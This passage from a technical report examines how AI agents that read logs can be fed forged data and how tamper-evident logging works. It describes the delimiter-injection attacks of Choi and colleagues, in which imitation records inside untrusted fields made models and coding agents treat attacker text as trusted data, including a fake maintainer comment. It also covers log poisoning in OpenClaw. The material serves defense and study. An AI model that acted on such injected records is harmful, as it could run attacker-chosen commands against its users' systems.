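A language model may also misread the structure of an escaped record. A correct JSON parser always treats a quotation mark escaped with a backslash as part of the string, but a language model infers where records begin and end from the text as a whole. If part of a username looks enough like a new record, the model may read it as one.

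Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested how often this happens. They distinguish trusted data, which a tool generates itself, from untrusted data, which outsiders can write. In an email, for example, the sender field is trusted and the body is untrusted. In "agent data injection", the model mistakes untrusted data for trusted data, whereas most research on prompt injection concerns models that mistake it for instructions.

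Choi and colleagues also define the attack formally. In slightly simplified notation, let I be the model's instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text. The attack succeeds when:

```
LLM(I, T, U + A)  ≈  LLM(I, T + A, U)
```

When the untrusted data contains the attacker's text, the model produces almost the same output as it would if the tool had generated that text. The agent continues its user's task using false data.

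The attacker puts characters that resemble the format's delimiters into an untrusted field. Choi and colleagues call this "probabilistic delimiter injection" because the characters don't have to be valid delimiters. A parser treats them as ordinary text, but a model sometimes treats them as structure.

Of the 157 test cases, 112 used JSON data such as emails, calendar events and GitHub comments, and 45 used web pages. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contained. In the main JSON attack, an untrusted field contained a complete imitation record with escaped quotation marks. The models returned the attacker's data in between 31.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) and 43.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) of attacks. These percentages are consistent with 67 attacks per model, so the best and worst models would differ by only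 eight attacks, too few to rank the models reliably.

Success rates were higher on web pages, ranging from 33.3% to 100%, but they are less useful for judging escaping. Real web agents do not escape the delimiters in their page summaries, so the attackers could use genuine delimiters.

Choi and colleagues then varied the false delimiters in the JSON attack on GPT-5.2:

| Delimiters in the imitation record | Success rate |
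|---|---|
| Escaped double quotation marks and braces | 41.8% |
| Single quotation marks and braces | 42.6% |
| Curly quotation marks and braces | 43.3% |
| Dollar signs and braces | 38.8% |
| Escaped double quotation marks and parentheses | 35.8% |

Dollar signs have no syntactic role in JSON, but they worked nearly as well as quotation marks. Imitating a complete record mattered more than the choice of character. Across the six models, false fields that did not form a proper record succeeded in only 11.8% to 20.0% of attacks. A list of characters to escape can therefore be complete for a parser but not for a language model.

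Removing the suspicious characters altogether reduced the attack's success rate on JSON to 3% or less. But the models' accuracy on the same questions without an attack fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses, file paths and other legitimate content also contain such characters. Logs are full of addresses and paths, so removing the characters there could reduce accuracy by a similar amount.

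A simpler defense was to add six random characters to every field name and tell the model to trust only fields with that suffix. This also kept the attack success rate on JSON to 3% or less, and reduced accuracy by no more than about seven percentage points.

The random suffix helped less in a test with a complete agent. Choi and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with email, files, chat and banking. Their 108 attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for 935 conventional instruction injections. The random suffix lowered the attacks' success rate only to 28.7%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a transaction in a history it was totaling. An operations agent does similar work when it counts errors or failed logins. The strictest defense, which tracked where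 each piece of data came from and restricted its use, stopped every attack but cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

The attack also worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The attacker posted a GitHub comment containing what looked like a second comment, in which a project maintainer recommended a command. When a user asked for the maintainer's fix to an error, the agents accepted the fake comment as the maintainer's. They asked for approval before running the command, but Claude Code's request repeated the attacker's claim by describing the package as "suggested by maintainer".

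None of these test cases used a log, but Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a similar experiment that did. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can read its own logs to troubleshoot its setup. It logged parts of failed connection requests without cleaning them, which let the researchers insert almost 14,800 characters. They sent text that imitated the end of one JSON log record and the start of another, with instructions in between. The agent read the text, recognized the injection and warned the user.

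This result is encouraging, but it concerns only one agent, and the planted text contained instructions that the agent could recognize as an attack. The imitation records that fooled models in Choi and colleagues' tests contained only false data, so a false log record that just reports an event may be harder to recognize.

### Do severity ratings still fit when agents read the logs?

The OpenClaw flaw has a low severity rating. The advisory in CIRCL's *GHSA-G27F-9QJV-22PM* (2026) classifies it as CWE-117 and describes the impact as limited unless the user feeds logs to a language model or other automation. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22438 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) gives it 3.1 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines the difficulty of an attack with the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The scorers assumed that an attack would be difficult,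 depend on some action by a user and cause only a slight loss of integrity.

Other recent cases of log forging have medium ratings. Morgan's first flaw scores 5.3 in Tenable's *CVE-2026-5078* (2026), and its second scores the same in OSV's *CVE-2026-15603* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6494* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, also gives 5.3 to a flaw in a Red Hat MCP server that let strangers add forged lines to its logs. MCP servers are meant for agents, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-6494* describes a human operator as the victim, because the false lines might persuade the operator to run dangerous commands.

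These scores reflect the damage to the log but not what a reader might do because of it. That is defensible when the reader is a person, who has to notice the line, believe it and decide to act. An agent can do the same within minutes and change systems that have no flaw of their own. If the scorers had kept OpenClaw's difficulty settings but assumed the agent would run commands that fully compromise another system, the CVSS formula would have given 8.3, a high rating. This is a worst case, since Eye Security could not get the agent to obey reliably and many agents have narrower permissions.

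Raising the rating of every log-forging flaw would be a mistake, though. A logging component's programmers cannot know who will read the logs, and security teams would have more trouble finding the flaws that matter to them. CVSS lets companies adjust a score for their own circumstances. A company has good reason to raise the score if its agent reads Morgan's logs and can run commands, but not if it only archives those logs.

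No adjustment to these scores covers field injection. A company that installs all three Morgan fixes will still have text from strangers in its logs, correctly escaped. Vulnerability databases don't list this as a flaw because an access log is meant to record requests. OpenClaw's maintainers went beyond escaping by shortening the logged text and advising users not to let agents automatically carry out instructions found in logs. A length limit leaves less room for an elaborate false report, but a false report can be as short as "login database is corrupt", which is 25 characters.

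## How do hash-chained and signed logs work, and what do they guarantee?

Hash-chained and signed logs protect against record tampering, in which an intruder changes, deletes or reorders existing log entries. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that 72% of incident response specialists have come across tampered logs, and some penetration-testing tools can take over a machine and wipe its logs with a single command.

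Hash-chained and signed logs can reveal tampering but not prevent it, and whether anybody notices depends on who checks the log, how often, and what the intruder could reach before the check. The simplest design is a chain of hashes. Most later designs add a feature to the chain because an intruder could defeat the version without that feature.

### A chain of hashes

Suppose that somebody logs in to the online shop with a stolen administrator's password, installs a malicious plug-in and uses it to take over the server. The log contains these entries:

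```
m1   09:14:07 login succeeded user=admin ip=203.0.113.24
m2   09:14:52 plug-in installed by user=admin
m3   09:15:30 stock update finished
```

The intruder controls the server from just after m2, and would like the first two entries to disappear or to blame somebody else.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous hash. If H is the hash function, the symbol || joins two pieces of data, and h0 is a fixed starting value, the rule is h_i = H(h_(i-1) || m_i). For the three entries this gives:

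```
h1 = H(h0 || m1)
h2 = H(h1 || m2)
h3 = H(h2 || m3)
```

Changing m1 changes h1, which changes h2 and h3. Removing an entry or swapping two also changes every hash from that point on. An auditor who has the original h3 can recompute the chain from the entries and detect any of these changes with one comparison.

But the chain is no help if the only copy is on the server. The hash function is public, so the intruder can rewrite m1, recompute all three hashes and overwrite the old ones. The new chain is consistent, so an auditor who sees nothing else has no reason to doubt it.

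### Keys that the server erases

A secret key k makes this harder. The server could compute a MAC over each hash, t_i = MAC(k, h_i), which nobody can do without k. But the server needs k to seal each new entry, so an intruder who controls the server can read k from memory and recompute every tag.

The solution is for the server to keep replacing the key and erasing the old one. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed this in a technical report in 1997, with a new key for each period of time. A year later, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined the idea with a hash chain and replaced the key after every entry. Each key is the hash of the one before, k_(i+1) = H(k_i):

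```
entry 1:   t1 = MAC(k1, h1)    compute k2 = H(k1), erase k1
entry 2:   t2 = MAC(k2, h2)    compute k3 = H(k2), erase k2
entry 3:   t3 = MAC(k3, h3)    compute k4 = H(k3), erase k3
```

Before the log starts, the server shares k1 with a separate trusted machine, which can compute all the later keys and check all the tags. The scheme has forward security, meaning that an intruder who takes over the server after the second entry finds only k3 and cannot work backwards to k2, because a hash function is impractical to reverse.

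The table shows what the intruder can do at that point, assuming that the trusted machine later checks every tag.

| Intruder's action | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Changes m1 or m2 | Fails, because a new tag would need k1 or k2 |
| Swaps m1 and m2, or removes only m1 | Fails, because the hashes no longer match the tags |
| Replaces m2 with a new second entry | Fails, because the intruder has k3 but not k2 |
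| Writes a false m3 | Passes |
| Deletes m2 and makes the log appear to end at m1 | Passes, unless the trusted machine knows that there was a second entry |

The false third entry passes because the intruder can make the server seal any entry. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover. If the intruder arrives after the server has written m2 but before it has erased k2, the second entry is unprotected too. Forward security therefore protects a log's older entries better than its newest ones, which are often the ones an agent reads during an incident.

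The trusted machine also has to check every tag. Schneier and Kelsey suggested a shortcut for checking a log while it is still on the server. Whoever is checking recomputes the hash chain and sends only the last hash and tag to the trusted machine, on the reasoning that the last hash covers everything before it. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), showed how an intruder can exploit this in what they call a delayed detection attack. In the shop's case, the intruder rewrites m2, recomputes h2 and h3, and uses k3 to make a valid t3. The last tag is correct, so the shortcut doesn't detect the change. The old t2 no longer matches, but nobody finds out until the trusted machine receives the whole log and checks each tag separately.

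### Cutting off the end of a log

Deleting the newest entries is called truncation. It is the most natural attack for an intruder, since the entries from just before the takeover are the incriminating ones. The remaining entries still have valid hashes and tags, so the log looks like a shorter, untouched one.

Schneier and Kelsey's server writes a special closing entry when it finishes a log and then erases its last key, so nobody can shorten a closed log unnoticed. This does not protect a log that is still open. The server could write entries at a fixed rate so that the trusted machine would know how many to expect, but most systems write an entry only when something happens. An auditor can also ask the server to log a fresh message just before an audit. If the server has replaced its key 5,000 times, the seal on that message will not match a log with only 4,000 entries.

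Ma and Tsudik's answer is to keep one tag for the whole log. The server computes a MAC for each new entry, combines it with the tag so far, and erases both the MAC and the previous tag. With g for the combined tag and g0 as a starting value:

```
g1 = H(g0 || MAC(k1, m1))
g2 = H(g1 || MAC(k2, m2))
```

An intruder who arrives after the second entry finds m1, m2, g2 and k3. To pass off a log containing only m1 as complete, the intruder needs g1, which the server has erased. Recomputing g1 requires k1, which the server has also erased, so the truncated log fails the check.

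The combined tag also saves space because it stays the same size however long the log becomes. Schneier and Kelsey's design adds a hash and a MAC to each entry, which together take 64 bytes at current lengths, or 64 MB for a million entries.

The disadvantage is that the check passes or fails for the whole log, so if one character has changed among a million entries, the auditor learns that something is wrong but not where. Storing the intermediate tags would help locate the change, but it would also let the intruder delete m2 and put back g1. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a logging system for Linux that avoids this problem by occasionally saving an encrypted copy of the current tag. The auditor can decrypt these copies to identify the entries that precede the first change, but the intruder cannot use them.

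All these designs assume that erased values are really gone. A snapshot of the server's memory from before the break-in would contain an older key and tag, and an intruder who found it could rewrite every log entry made after the snapshot.

### Letting outsiders check the log

Anyone who can check a MAC can also make one, so an auditor who has k1 can rewrite the shop's entire log and seal it again. Ma and Tsudik reduce this risk by keeping two combined tags with separate starting keys, one for the auditor and one for the trusted machine. A dishonest auditor can forge the first tag but not the second. The trusted machine will therefore eventually catch the forgery, though other auditors will not.

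Digital signatures avoid the problem by separating the creation of a log from its verification, as *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) did with public-key cryptography. The server must still replace and erase its private keys, or an intruder could steal one key and re-sign the whole history. Ma and Tsudik combined signatures the same way as MACs, so that one signature covers the whole log and resists truncation. An outside authority certifies the server's public key when the log starts, and anyone with a copy of the log can then check it without contacting a trusted machine.

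Signatures of this kind are slow. Ma and Tsudik measured three schemes on a 2008 laptop. The fastest took 5.55 milliseconds to sign each entry, or about 180 entries per second, and 21 seconds to verify 10,000 entries. The slowest took 30 milliseconds per entry and five and a half minutes to verify the same log. Current hardware is faster, but an operating system can produce hundreds of thousands of events per second, so designers of high-volume logs usually sign a hash that covers many entries, and do so only periodically.

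### Checkpoints that another party keeps

The plain hash chain failed because the intruder could overwrite the only copy of the final hash. If the server regularly sends a copy of its latest hash, called a checkpoint, to someone outside the intruder's reach, the chain can reveal tampering even without a secret key. Suppose the shop's server sent h2 to another company at 09:15. The intruder can still rewrite m1 and recompute the chain, but the new h2 will differ from the other company's copy.

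A checkpoint reveals almost nothing about the entries and takes up 32 bytes, so it requires sending much less data than the whole log. But it cannot restore an entry that the intruder has deleted. Sending every entry elsewhere as soon as the server writes it preserves a copy, and Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that their method is unnecessary wherever a fast, reliable and permanent connection makes this possible. The copy can also be on paper, which an intruder cannot erase over a network. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through a laboratory's computers in the 1980s, had attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

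How often the company should send checkpoints depends on how much history it is willing to lose. If it sends one after every 100 entries and doesn't use forward-secure keys, an intruder can rewrite up to the last 100 entries without contradicting any record kept outside the server.

Ordinary servers can keep each other's checkpoints. Schneier and Kelsey describe how several servers can record each other's latest hashes in their own logs, so that an intruder would have to alter the logs on all of them to hide a change. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares more formal arrangements for a log of an AI agent's own actions. It recommends write-once storage for a company's internal audits. Two companies that trust the same third party can use that party's timestamps or public log. If companies in a dispute have not agreed on anyone to trust, the paper suggests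 publishing the checkpoints on a blockchain, and reports a cost of $2.30 for 100,000 entries with one checkpoint per 100 entries.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

A hash chain is inefficient when an auditor wants to check only one entry. The auditor has to recompute every hash from that entry to the latest checkpoint, which may be millions of steps away. A Merkle tree shortens the work by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until one hash remains. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates this with a tree of four records. In simplified notation:

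```
a = H(m1)      b = H(m2)      c = H(m3)      d = H(m4)

      ab = H(a || b)                cd = H(c || d)

                  root = H(ab || cd)
```

(Real designs also mark whether a hash covers an entry or a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.)

Suppose an auditor has a trusted copy of the root and wants to check that m3 is in the log. The log's operator supplies m3 and the hashes d and ab. The auditor computes c from m3, then cd from c and d, then the root from ab and cd. If the result matches the trusted root, m3 is the third entry in the log, and the auditor does not need to see the other three entries.

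The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. A million is about 2^20, so a proof for one entry in a log of a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, made this practical for logs that keep growing. In a log of 80 million events, their prototype could prove that a randomly chosen event was present with about 3 KB of data. A hash chain would need an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 MB. (The 3 KB is more than the bare minimum of hashes, partly because the proof also includes the path to the newest event.)

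Their "history tree" can also prove that a newer version of the log extends an older one. Suppose that an auditor holds the root from when the log had three entries and receives a new root for seven. The operator sends five hashes:

1. one hash that covers entries 1 and 2
2. the hash of entry 3
3. the hash of entry 4
4. one hash that covers entries 5 and 6
5. the hash of entry 7

The auditor uses the first two to rebuild the old root and all five to rebuild the new one. If both match, the first three entries are the same in both versions. The auditor can then keep only the new root.

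This protects against a more powerful adversary than forward-secure keys do. Schneier and Kelsey assume the server is honest until someone breaks into it, whereas Crosby and Wallach assume the log's operator may be dishonest from the start. A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show each to a different auditor, with valid signatures and proofs for both. The auditors can discover this only by comparing the roots they received.

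The protection therefore depends on regular checks. An operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular root can tamper with the entries under it. Crosby and Wallach require every root to have some chance of being audited and at least one auditor to be honest. Their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 with the signing moved elsewhere, so signing took far more processor time than maintaining the tree.

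### Signed syslog, the systemd journal, CloudTrail and Certificate Transparency

Syslog is a format and protocol for sending log messages between machines. RFC 5848, a 2010 internet standard, adds signatures without changing the messages. The sender periodically sends an extra message containing a signed list of the hashes of recent messages. Counters in these lists let the receiver put messages in order and notice when some are missing. The sender does not have to replace its private key after each list, so an intruder who steals the key can sign new lists for old messages. A receiver that has already stored the genuine lists would still have them as evidence.

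The journal of systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, has an optional feature called Forward Secure Sealing. As in Schneier and Kelsey's design, the machine replaces and erases its keys, but by default it does this every 15 minutes rather than after every entry. The administrator stores a separate verification key off the machine. An intruder who takes over the machine 14 minutes into an interval gets the current key and can rewrite everything logged in those 14 minutes. Changing the key after each entry would prevent this but take more computation, a trade-off that Paccagnella and colleagues point out in any scheme that uses one key for many entries.

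The sealing feature has also had flaws. According to three 2023 entries in the public CVE database of vulnerabilities, an attacker could alter past events in a file sealed by systemd version 253 and adjust the file so that the integrity check reported no error. An attacker could also truncate a file and resume sealing without an error, or hide sealed messages from some views of the log. The database also records that systemd's developers denied that any of these were security vulnerabilities. Either way, a program that checks a log can miss changes that the underlying cryptography would reveal.

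CloudTrail records the calls that users and programs make to control an AWS account, such as calls to create a server or change a permission. If the customer turns on validation, AWS produces a digest file every hour with a SHA-256 hash of each log file it delivered. AWS signs each digest with an RSA private key and links it to the previous one, forming a chain. The customer can use the digests to check whether anyone has changed or deleted a log file since delivery. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) notes in *NovaFabric* that this covers CloudTrail's records of calls and not AWS's other telemetry.

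Certificate Transparency is the best-known use of Merkle trees for logs. A website's certificate links the site to its public key, and a certificate authority can issue one to an impostor by mistake or after a break-in. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where site owners can look for any they did not request. Each log's operator signs the current root. Google, describing data structures of this kind, expects ordinary clients to check short proofs and a few dedicated auditors to download everything. The log proves only that a certificate is on public record, so the site's owner has to judge whether it is legitimate.

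These four systems are exceptions. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of 11 tools that record what AI agents do, including products from Datadog and LangChain. None used cryptography to make its stored records tamper-evident.

### The gap between an event and its seal

A seal protects a log entry only from the moment the system computes it. On Linux, the core of the operating system (the kernel) writes log messages to a queue, and a separate program later removes, seals and stores them. *Faster Yet Safer*, by Hoang, Wu and Yuan, describes an attack that exploits this delay, published in 2020 by Riccardo Paccagnella and others. The intruder triggers a burst of events to lengthen the queue, takes control of the machine while the incriminating messages are still waiting, and alters them before they are sealed, so the altered messages receive valid seals. According to Hoang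 and colleagues, the attack broke every existing secure logging system for Linux.

Paccagnella's team responded with KennyLoggings, which seals each message inside the kernel before it enters the queue. This slowed log-heavy applications by 8–11% and individual system calls by 40–53% on a machine running many tasks at once. To save time, KennyLoggings also kept 200,000 pre-generated keys in memory, which gives an attacker more secrets to steal. QuickLog2, from Hoang and colleagues, keeps one combined tag and only 48 bytes of secret data. It seals a 256-byte message in 205 nanoseconds, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings.

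Even with fast sealing, a logging system can lose entries if its other parts cannot keep up. Zhao and colleagues put QuickLog2 through seven stress tests and found that it lost between 31% and 98% of log data. They attribute this mainly to Linux's standard audit software, which QuickLog2 relies on and which discards messages under heavy load. Nitro, which they built without that software, lost at most 2.2%. eAudit, which does not seal its logs, lost up to 4.9% in the same tests, so sealing need not increase losses. The tests deliberately overload the machine, so losses in normal use should be lower. Checking the surviving entries cannot recover an event that the system dropped before recording it.

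Trusted hardware addresses the theft of signing keys. Custos, a system by Paccagnella and colleagues, keeps its key in an enclave, a protected area of the processor that even the operating system cannot read. An intruder who controls the machine still cannot copy the key, so Custos doesn't need a new one for each entry. It hashes each entry in the enclave and signs only when an auditor asks. This let it process more than a million events per second, compared with 1,266 for an earlier enclave-based system on the same hardware, and slowed heavy workloads by 2–7%. In a network of 100 machines that audited one another at random, an intruder who deleted entries would soon be caught.

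However, Custos hashes an entry only after the kernel has passed it to the audit software, so the queue appears to remain exposed to the later attack. This is consistent with Hoang and colleagues' claim that the attack broke all earlier systems.

Other designs try to keep entries out of the intruder's reach. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) uses a separate audit device. According to Hoang and colleagues, the machine waits while the device stores each critical entry, and other entries reach the device within 15 milliseconds. This preserves entries as well as revealing changes to them, but the company has to install the device, which is difficult on rented cloud servers. Nitro needs no special hardware and seals entries in the kernel, so an intruder who takes over later can delete them, but not without being detected.

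The table brings together the measured costs. They come from different machines and workloads, so they show rough magnitudes and not a ranking.

| System | Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| KennyLoggings | One tag per entry, in the kernel | 8–11% slowdown on log-heavy applications |
| QuickLog2 | One combined tag, in the kernel | 205 nanoseconds per 256-byte entry |
| Custos | Hashes in an enclave, signatures on request | 2–7% slowdown on heavy workloads |
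| Nitro | A combined tag for each processor core, in the kernel | Up to 2.2% of log data lost in stress tests |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Hash chain, Merkle trees and outside checkpoints | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry |

Sealing adds the most overhead when a log records every system call. An application that reports errors writes far fewer entries. Agent Flight Recorder is relatively slow, at 48 microseconds per entry, but it could still seal about 20,000 entries per second, so speed is not a good reason to leave error logs unsealed.

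### Guarantees and assumptions

The table below compares what each construction guarantees about entries that the system sealed before an intruder took control. "Missing entries" are sealed entries that were later removed, not events that the system never recorded. "Origin" shows who could have made a valid seal. The table does not cover whether an entry is true.

| Construction | Unchanged content and order | Missing entries | Origin | Public checking | Assumption |
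|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain stored only with the log | No | No | Anyone | Yes, but it proves nothing | The intruder cannot rewrite the chain |
| Hash chain with one fixed MAC key | Only while the key is secret | Only while the key is secret, and not at the end | Any holder of the key, including auditors | No | The intruder never gets the key |
| Hash chain with a new MAC key for each entry | Yes | Yes, except at the end of an open log | Any holder of the first key | No | The server erases old keys, and the auditor checks every tag |
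| One combined MAC for the whole log | Yes | Yes, including at the end | Any holder of the first key | No | Nobody can recover old keys or tags |
| One combined signature with changing private keys | Yes | Yes, including at the end | The server that holds the private key | Yes | Nobody can recover old keys or signatures, and the public key is genuine |
| Hash chain with outside checkpoints | Up to the last checkpoint | Up to the last checkpoint | Unknown, unless the server signs the checkpoints | Yes, for anyone with the entries and checkpoints | The intruder cannot alter the outside copies |
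| Merkle tree with signed roots | Up to the last root that auditors hold | Up to the last root that auditors hold | The holder of the log's signing key | Yes, with short proofs | At least one honest auditor checks the roots, and auditors compare them |

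## Whose signature is on a log entry by the time an agent reads it?

In most monitoring systems, nobody has signed the entry. Several programs handle it on its way to the agent, and any of them could sign it, but each signature would cover only that program's part. The application's signature would be the most informative, because the application is closest to the event. However, monitoring systems routinely change entries after the application sends them, and almost any change invalidates the signature. Error reports from browsers and phones are even harder to authenticate, because whoever holds the device can extract a key from the code running on it.

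### One entry's route to the agent

In the shop's failed login, a stranger typed "login database is corrupt" as a username. The application gives the event to a logging library, which turns it into a record with named fields. The library sends the record to a collector, a program that gathers telemetry from many applications, modifies it and forwards it. The monitoring service's intake accepts the record, and the service's database stores it.

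Later, an agent asks for recent login errors. An MCP server passes the request to the service's query interface, formats the answer as text, and returns it to the agent's runtime. The runtime is the ordinary software that runs the model's tools and puts their output into the model's context.

| Step | Possible signer | What a valid signature would show |
|---|---|---|
| Application and logging library | The login process | This process wrote these bytes, including the username |
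| Collector | The collector | This collector forwarded this version of the record |
| Intake | The monitoring service | The service accepted this record for this project at this time |
| Storage | The database, or a program that seals its contents | The record has not changed since the database stored it |
| Query interface | The monitoring service | The service returned these records for this query |
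| MCP server | The MCP server | This server returned this text in reply to this tool call |
| Runtime | The runtime | The tool call took place and produced this output |

All seven signatures could be valid on the shop's entry while the login database worked perfectly.

Some products already sign logs near the source. Ping Identity sells a server that signs each group of messages as it writes them to disk. NXLog's *HMAC Message Integrity (pm_hmac)* describes a module that runs in a separate log-forwarding program and adds a chained tag to each message it handles. If an attacker inserts messages at the source, the module tags those too and, as NXLog warns, "the activity will go unnoticed". NXLog is phasing the module out.

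*Tier-1 Audit Log Processing and Security Proposals*, a design document, compares signing at the source with hashing at the collector. Hashing at the collector is easier to manage because one program does all the cryptography. The collector can also return the hash to the application as a receipt, so the application can check that the right text arrived. But the hash covers the text as it was when the collector computed the hash, so a later reader cannot rule out that the text was changed inside the collector before then.

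OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model* defines twelve fields for a log record, but none is dedicated to a signature or other proof of authenticity. The Resource field describes the system that produced the record, but the sender fills it in. Any program that can send records to the collector can therefore enter the login service's name there.

### Giving servers keys of their own

A signature identifies the login process only if the verifier knows which key belongs to that process. SPIFFE, a set of open standards for identifying programs, solves this problem for servers. The shop's login process might be named `spiffe://shop.example/web-login`. According to SPIFFE's *Working with SVIDs*, the process can obtain a private key tied to its name, for signing data, and a short-lived certificate that other programs can verify. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes software that implements the standards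 by running a helper program on each machine. The helper checks the identity of every process that asks for credentials, so the administrator does not have to put a permanent password in the application's settings.

Short-lived certificates suit connections better than logs, because an agent may read a log entry weeks after the certificate has expired. The verifier then needs a copy of the old certificate and evidence that the process signed the entry while the certificate was valid, such as a checkpoint that another company holds.

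### Encrypted connections protect one hop at a time

Many companies rely on encrypted connections instead of signed records. TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, encrypts data between two programs, detects changes on the way and lets the client check which server it has reached. With mutual TLS, the server checks the client's certificate as well. OpenTelemetry's *Collector configuration best practices* recommends encryption and authentication for collectors, and both are worth having. But the protection ends where the connection ends:

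```
application  ==TLS==>  collector  ==TLS==>  monitoring service
```

The collector decrypts the record, processes the plain text, and sends the result over a new connection with new keys. The monitoring service can verify that the collector sent the record, but not that the login process wrote it. If an intruder on the collector changed "no such user" to "database unreachable", both connections would remain valid. TLS also attaches no proof to the stored record that an agent could check later.

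In OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.11.0*, which defines how telemetry travels between programs, an acknowledgement covers delivery between one client and one server. Guarantees across several hops are outside the specification's scope. If an application sends a record to a monitoring service through a collector, an acknowledgement therefore confirms that the collector accepted the record, but not that the monitoring service did.

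A proxy also complicates machine identities. SPIFFE recommends certificates over tokens because an attacker who intercepts a token can use it to impersonate the program. But it acknowledges that a token may be the only option when a proxy or load balancer sits between two programs. The proxy ends the TLS connection, so the receiving program never gets the sender's certificate. A token can pass through the proxy, but it only identifies the sender and doesn't protect the log text sent with it.

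### How ordinary processing breaks a signature

Suppose that the login process signs its record, and the collector then masks the visitor's address for privacy and adds the name of the server cluster:

```
signed:    {"event":"login_failed","user":"login database is corrupt",
            "ip":"203.0.113.24"}
received:  {"event":"login_failed","user":"login database is corrupt",
            "ip":"****","cluster":"eu-1"}
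```

Once a signed log entry is changed, its signature no longer matches, and the verifier cannot tell from the failed check whether the collector masked an address or an intruder rewrote the record.

Collectors exist largely to make such changes. OpenTelemetry's *Processors* lists 35 components that transform, filter or enrich telemetry, and none is for signing or verifying it. The processor that adds details of the server cluster is among the most widely deployed parts of the project, according to Datadog (2026).

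| Change | Effect on a signature from the source |
|---|---|
| Parsing | The signed line of text becomes a set of fields, and the original bytes are gone |
| Redaction | A value that the signature covers is missing |
| Sampling | Each surviving record still verifies, but a signature over a whole batch does not |
| Deduplication | Many records become one, with a count that the source never signed |
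| Truncation | The end of the signed text is missing |
| Summarizing | The text is new, and the source has signed none of it |

Sampling also weakens the evidence from a hash chain. The reader can see that records are missing, but cannot tell whether the collector dropped them to save space or an intruder deleted them.

A log entry may lose its signature before an agent reads it. OpenTelemetry's redaction processor can delete every attribute that is not on an approved list, so it would delete a signature stored as an attribute unless an administrator had listed it. Putting the signature in a new top-level field would not help, because the OTLP specification requires receivers to ignore JSON fields they do not recognize.

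A record can fail the check even when its meaning has not changed. OTLP can carry the same record in a binary format or as JSON, and its JSON rules allow a large whole number to be written as a number or a string. The signer and verifier must therefore agree on one exact form, called a canonical form, and convert the record to it before hashing. According to the Tier-1 proposals, tiny differences between implementations break validation, and this becomes more likely as the number of applications grows.

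### Keeping the original, re-signing, or signing each field

The simplest remedy is to keep the signed original beside the processed copy. OpenTelemetry's *Log* defines an attribute for this, `log.record.original`, which holds the complete text of a record that arrived as a string. OpenTelemetry's *General logs attributes* lists it as optional and still in development. OpenTelemetry also advises programmers to limit the attribute's size, but a signature over the full text would fail if any of the text were cut off.

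Keeping the original can defeat redaction. If the collector masks a card number only in the processed copy, anyone who can read the original can still see it. The company may have to store the originals separately, under tighter access rules. Verifying the original doesn't verify the processed copy, so the agent's software has to show the model the original or rebuild the processed copy from it.

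*Tampering Resistance*, an action plan for OpenTelemetry pipelines, proposes re-signing, in which the application signs the record, and the collector verifies it, makes its changes and signs the new version for the next program. This fits existing pipelines well, because each program needs to check only the previous signer. But the agent then has to trust every program along the way. An intruder who controls the collector can replace a genuine record with a false one and sign it. If each signature also covered a hash of the version the signer had received, an investigator with copies of those versions could at least find where the text changed.

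The application could also hash each field separately and sign the list of hashes. With a fresh random value r for each field, and an encoding that marks where each piece begins and ends, this gives:

```
f1 = H("event" || r1 || "login_failed")
f2 = H("user"  || r2 || "login database is corrupt")
f3 = H("ip"    || r3 || "203.0.113.24")

signature = Sign(private key, f1 || f2 || f3)
```

To hide the address, the collector removes it along with r3 and passes on f3. The verifier recomputes f1 and f2 from the visible fields, uses f3 as supplied, and checks the signature. If f3 were computed without the random value r3, a reader could recover the address by hashing all 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses until one matched. The single signature over the list prevents anyone from combining fields from two records. The method does not help if the collector shortens the text within a field. The collector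 also has to sign anything it adds.

For an agent that repairs systems, keeping the original is the best choice when the logs contain little personal data, because trusted code can build any view the agent needs from verified text. Field hashes suit logs that contain addresses and customer names. Re-signing is the easiest to add to an existing pipeline, but it proves little more to the agent than which collector handled the record last.

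### Error reports from browsers and phones

The shop can protect a private key on its own server, but not one in code that it sends to visitors. Sentry's key for error reports, the DSN, is public. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* acknowledges that anyone can use the key to send events "with any information they want", though it calls this rare. Sentry's *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability* says that it is not, because the key only identifies the project that should receive the events. The key on an error report therefore shows where the sender wanted the report to go, but not who sent it.

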